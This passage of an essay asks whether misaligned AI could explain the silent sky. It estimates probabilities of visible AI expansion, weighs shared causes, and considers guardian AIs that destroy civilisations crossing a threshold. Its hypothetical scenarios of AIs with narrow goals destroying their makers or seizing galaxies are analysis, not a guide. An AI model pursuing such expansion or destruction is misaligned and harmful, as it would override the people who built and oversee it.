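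Our existence is therefore evidence against a perimeter around us. Suppose you initially put the chance of one at 50% and thought that nine in ten guardians would have interfered with Earth by now. Seeing no interference would lower the chance to about 9%. Someone who distrusts inferences from one's own survival would lower it by less. Either way, the evidence concerns only the region that includes us. A guardian 50,000 light years away with a perimeter of 100 light years would never have interfered with Earth.

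A perimeter is easier to reconcile with our existence if the guardian acts only when a species passes some threshold. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that most species like ours might live inside the territory of an earlier species' AI, which lets them get as far as we have but forbids them to colonise galaxies. Another called a similar idea the "Berzerker's Garden". The Galaxy's first civilisation, in this version, buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet that destroy anyone who tries to convert the Galaxy to their own purposes, perhaps after a warning.

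Humanity is well below any threshold of this kind. The fastest probes it has sent out of the Solar System would take about 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and they can't copy themselves. Nobody has begun to build a laser that could threaten a planet light years away.

But it isn't obvious why a guardian would wait. It might fear that destroying young civilisations would alarm an older rival, or its makers might have given it some concern for other species along with its main goal. It might also trust an armed picket to stop dangerous work in the first year. But if Garrett is right about the timing, a young civilisation can build a superintelligence within a couple of centuries of inventing radio, and the picket might then face an opponent as clever as itself. An AI that cared only about its own planet's safety would probably set a low threshold or none. A high threshold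 fits better with a guardian that was also made to care about other species, and the goals of such an AI are no longer tied purely to home.

### Why a few exceptions spoil the explanation

Misaligned AI can explain a silent sky only if almost none of the AIs expand visibly. Suppose that *N* AIs arose near enough and long enough ago for us to have seen them if they had, and that each had an independent chance *p* of doing so. The chance that we see nothing is

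(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| AIs we could have seen (*N*) | Chance of silence if *p* is 1% | Value of *p* that gives an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 |
| 1 million | practically zero | 0.0000007 |

If each of 1,000 AIs independently had a 1% chance of expanding visibly, the probability that none would do so would be about 0.00004. For that probability to be at least 50%, each AI's chance could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

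*N* could be much larger than the number of AIs in our own Galaxy, because machines that can cross between galaxies would be visible from far away. If only one in a thousand of the roughly eight million galaxies within a billion light years had produced an AI early enough for us to see the results, *N* would be 8,000, and *p* would have to be below about 0.00009.

The commenter who first suggested self-contained AIs in the 2012 thread still thought AI was unlikely to be the filter, because there would be so many cases. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to any explanation that relies on everyone behaving alike, since one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, is enough to make it fail. Olson argues that even if most advanced species were monks with no interest in worldly gain, a carelessly designed AI could produce one of the largest phenomena anyone could observe.

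An AI with a goal tied to home won't necessarily be one of the quiet ones. The goal may have no upper limit, the AI may occupy a large region for defence, or an outpost may stop serving home. The more machines the AI sends out, the harder it is to keep *p* below one in a thousand.

### When the cases share a cause

The formula treats each AI as a separate throw of the dice, but the AIs might have something in common that keeps them all at home. Every civilisation might discover the same method of building AI, for example, and that method might always produce narrow goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a cause exists and is fully effective. If it doesn't exist, each of the 1,000 AIs has its 1% chance of expanding visibly as before. The probability of silence is then

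0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.10,

which is more than two thousand times as high as in the independent case.

The objection is sound, but it requires a cause that works almost perfectly. If every civilisation used the same method and it failed 1% of the time, the chance of silence would again be 0.00004. Misaligned AIs come from mistakes, and builders on different planets would presumably make different mistakes. The method would also have to produce narrow goals even when its users wanted something else, such as an empire.

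A simpler explanation for a silent sky is that there were never any AIs within view. If you give equal odds to there having been none and there having been 1,000, and keep the 10% chance of a shared cause in the second case, a silent sky leaves odds of about ten to one in favor of none. A shared cause is far more plausible than 1,000 AIs independently staying home, but rarity remains the better explanation unless you already had strong reasons to expect many AIs.

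The most convincing shared cause is enforcement. Sandberg and colleagues observe that one old civilisation could impose the same restraint on everyone in its territory, which would look like universal agreement from inside. A guardian that stopped all later expansion would have this effect even if most of the AIs it restrained wanted the whole Galaxy. The explanation would then depend on one outcome instead of a thousand, namely whether the first AI to control the region was quiet and effective. But it would no longer support the claim that AIs stay home, because at least one would have spread everywhere and the rest would stay only because it stopped them. It also requires the kind of threshold that a guardian with a purely home-tied goal has little reason to adopt.

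### If most AIs stayed home

Home-tied goals could still be common. Suppose 90% of misaligned AIs never expand visibly. If 30 misaligned AIs had arisen within view, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing nothing, so we could be fairly confident that there have been fewer. If 99% never expand visibly, that limit rises to about 300, and if 99.9% never do, to about 3,000. Seeing nothing is therefore weaker evidence that AI rarely destroys its makers than the visibility objection implies.

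AIs staying home would explain only a small part of the Great Filter. On the rough figure given earlier, the chance of a star producing visible colonisers is about one in 10<sup>22</sup>. If 99.9% of AIs stay home, that accounts for a factor of a thousand and leaves a factor of 10<sup>19</sup> for everything else, such as the difficulty of starting life or of evolving intelligence. For staying home to account for more than half of the 22 orders of magnitude, fewer than one AI in 10<sup>11</sup> would have to leave, and nothing known about how goals arise in AI systems supports a number like that.

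In such a universe most AIs would live around a single star, but the few that expanded would hold most of the occupied stars. If one AI in a thousand took a million galaxies and the rest kept one star each, nearly every occupied star would belong to an AI that expanded. A home-tied AI that worked this out would know that the AIs most likely to reach it were the expanding ones, which were the least like itself.
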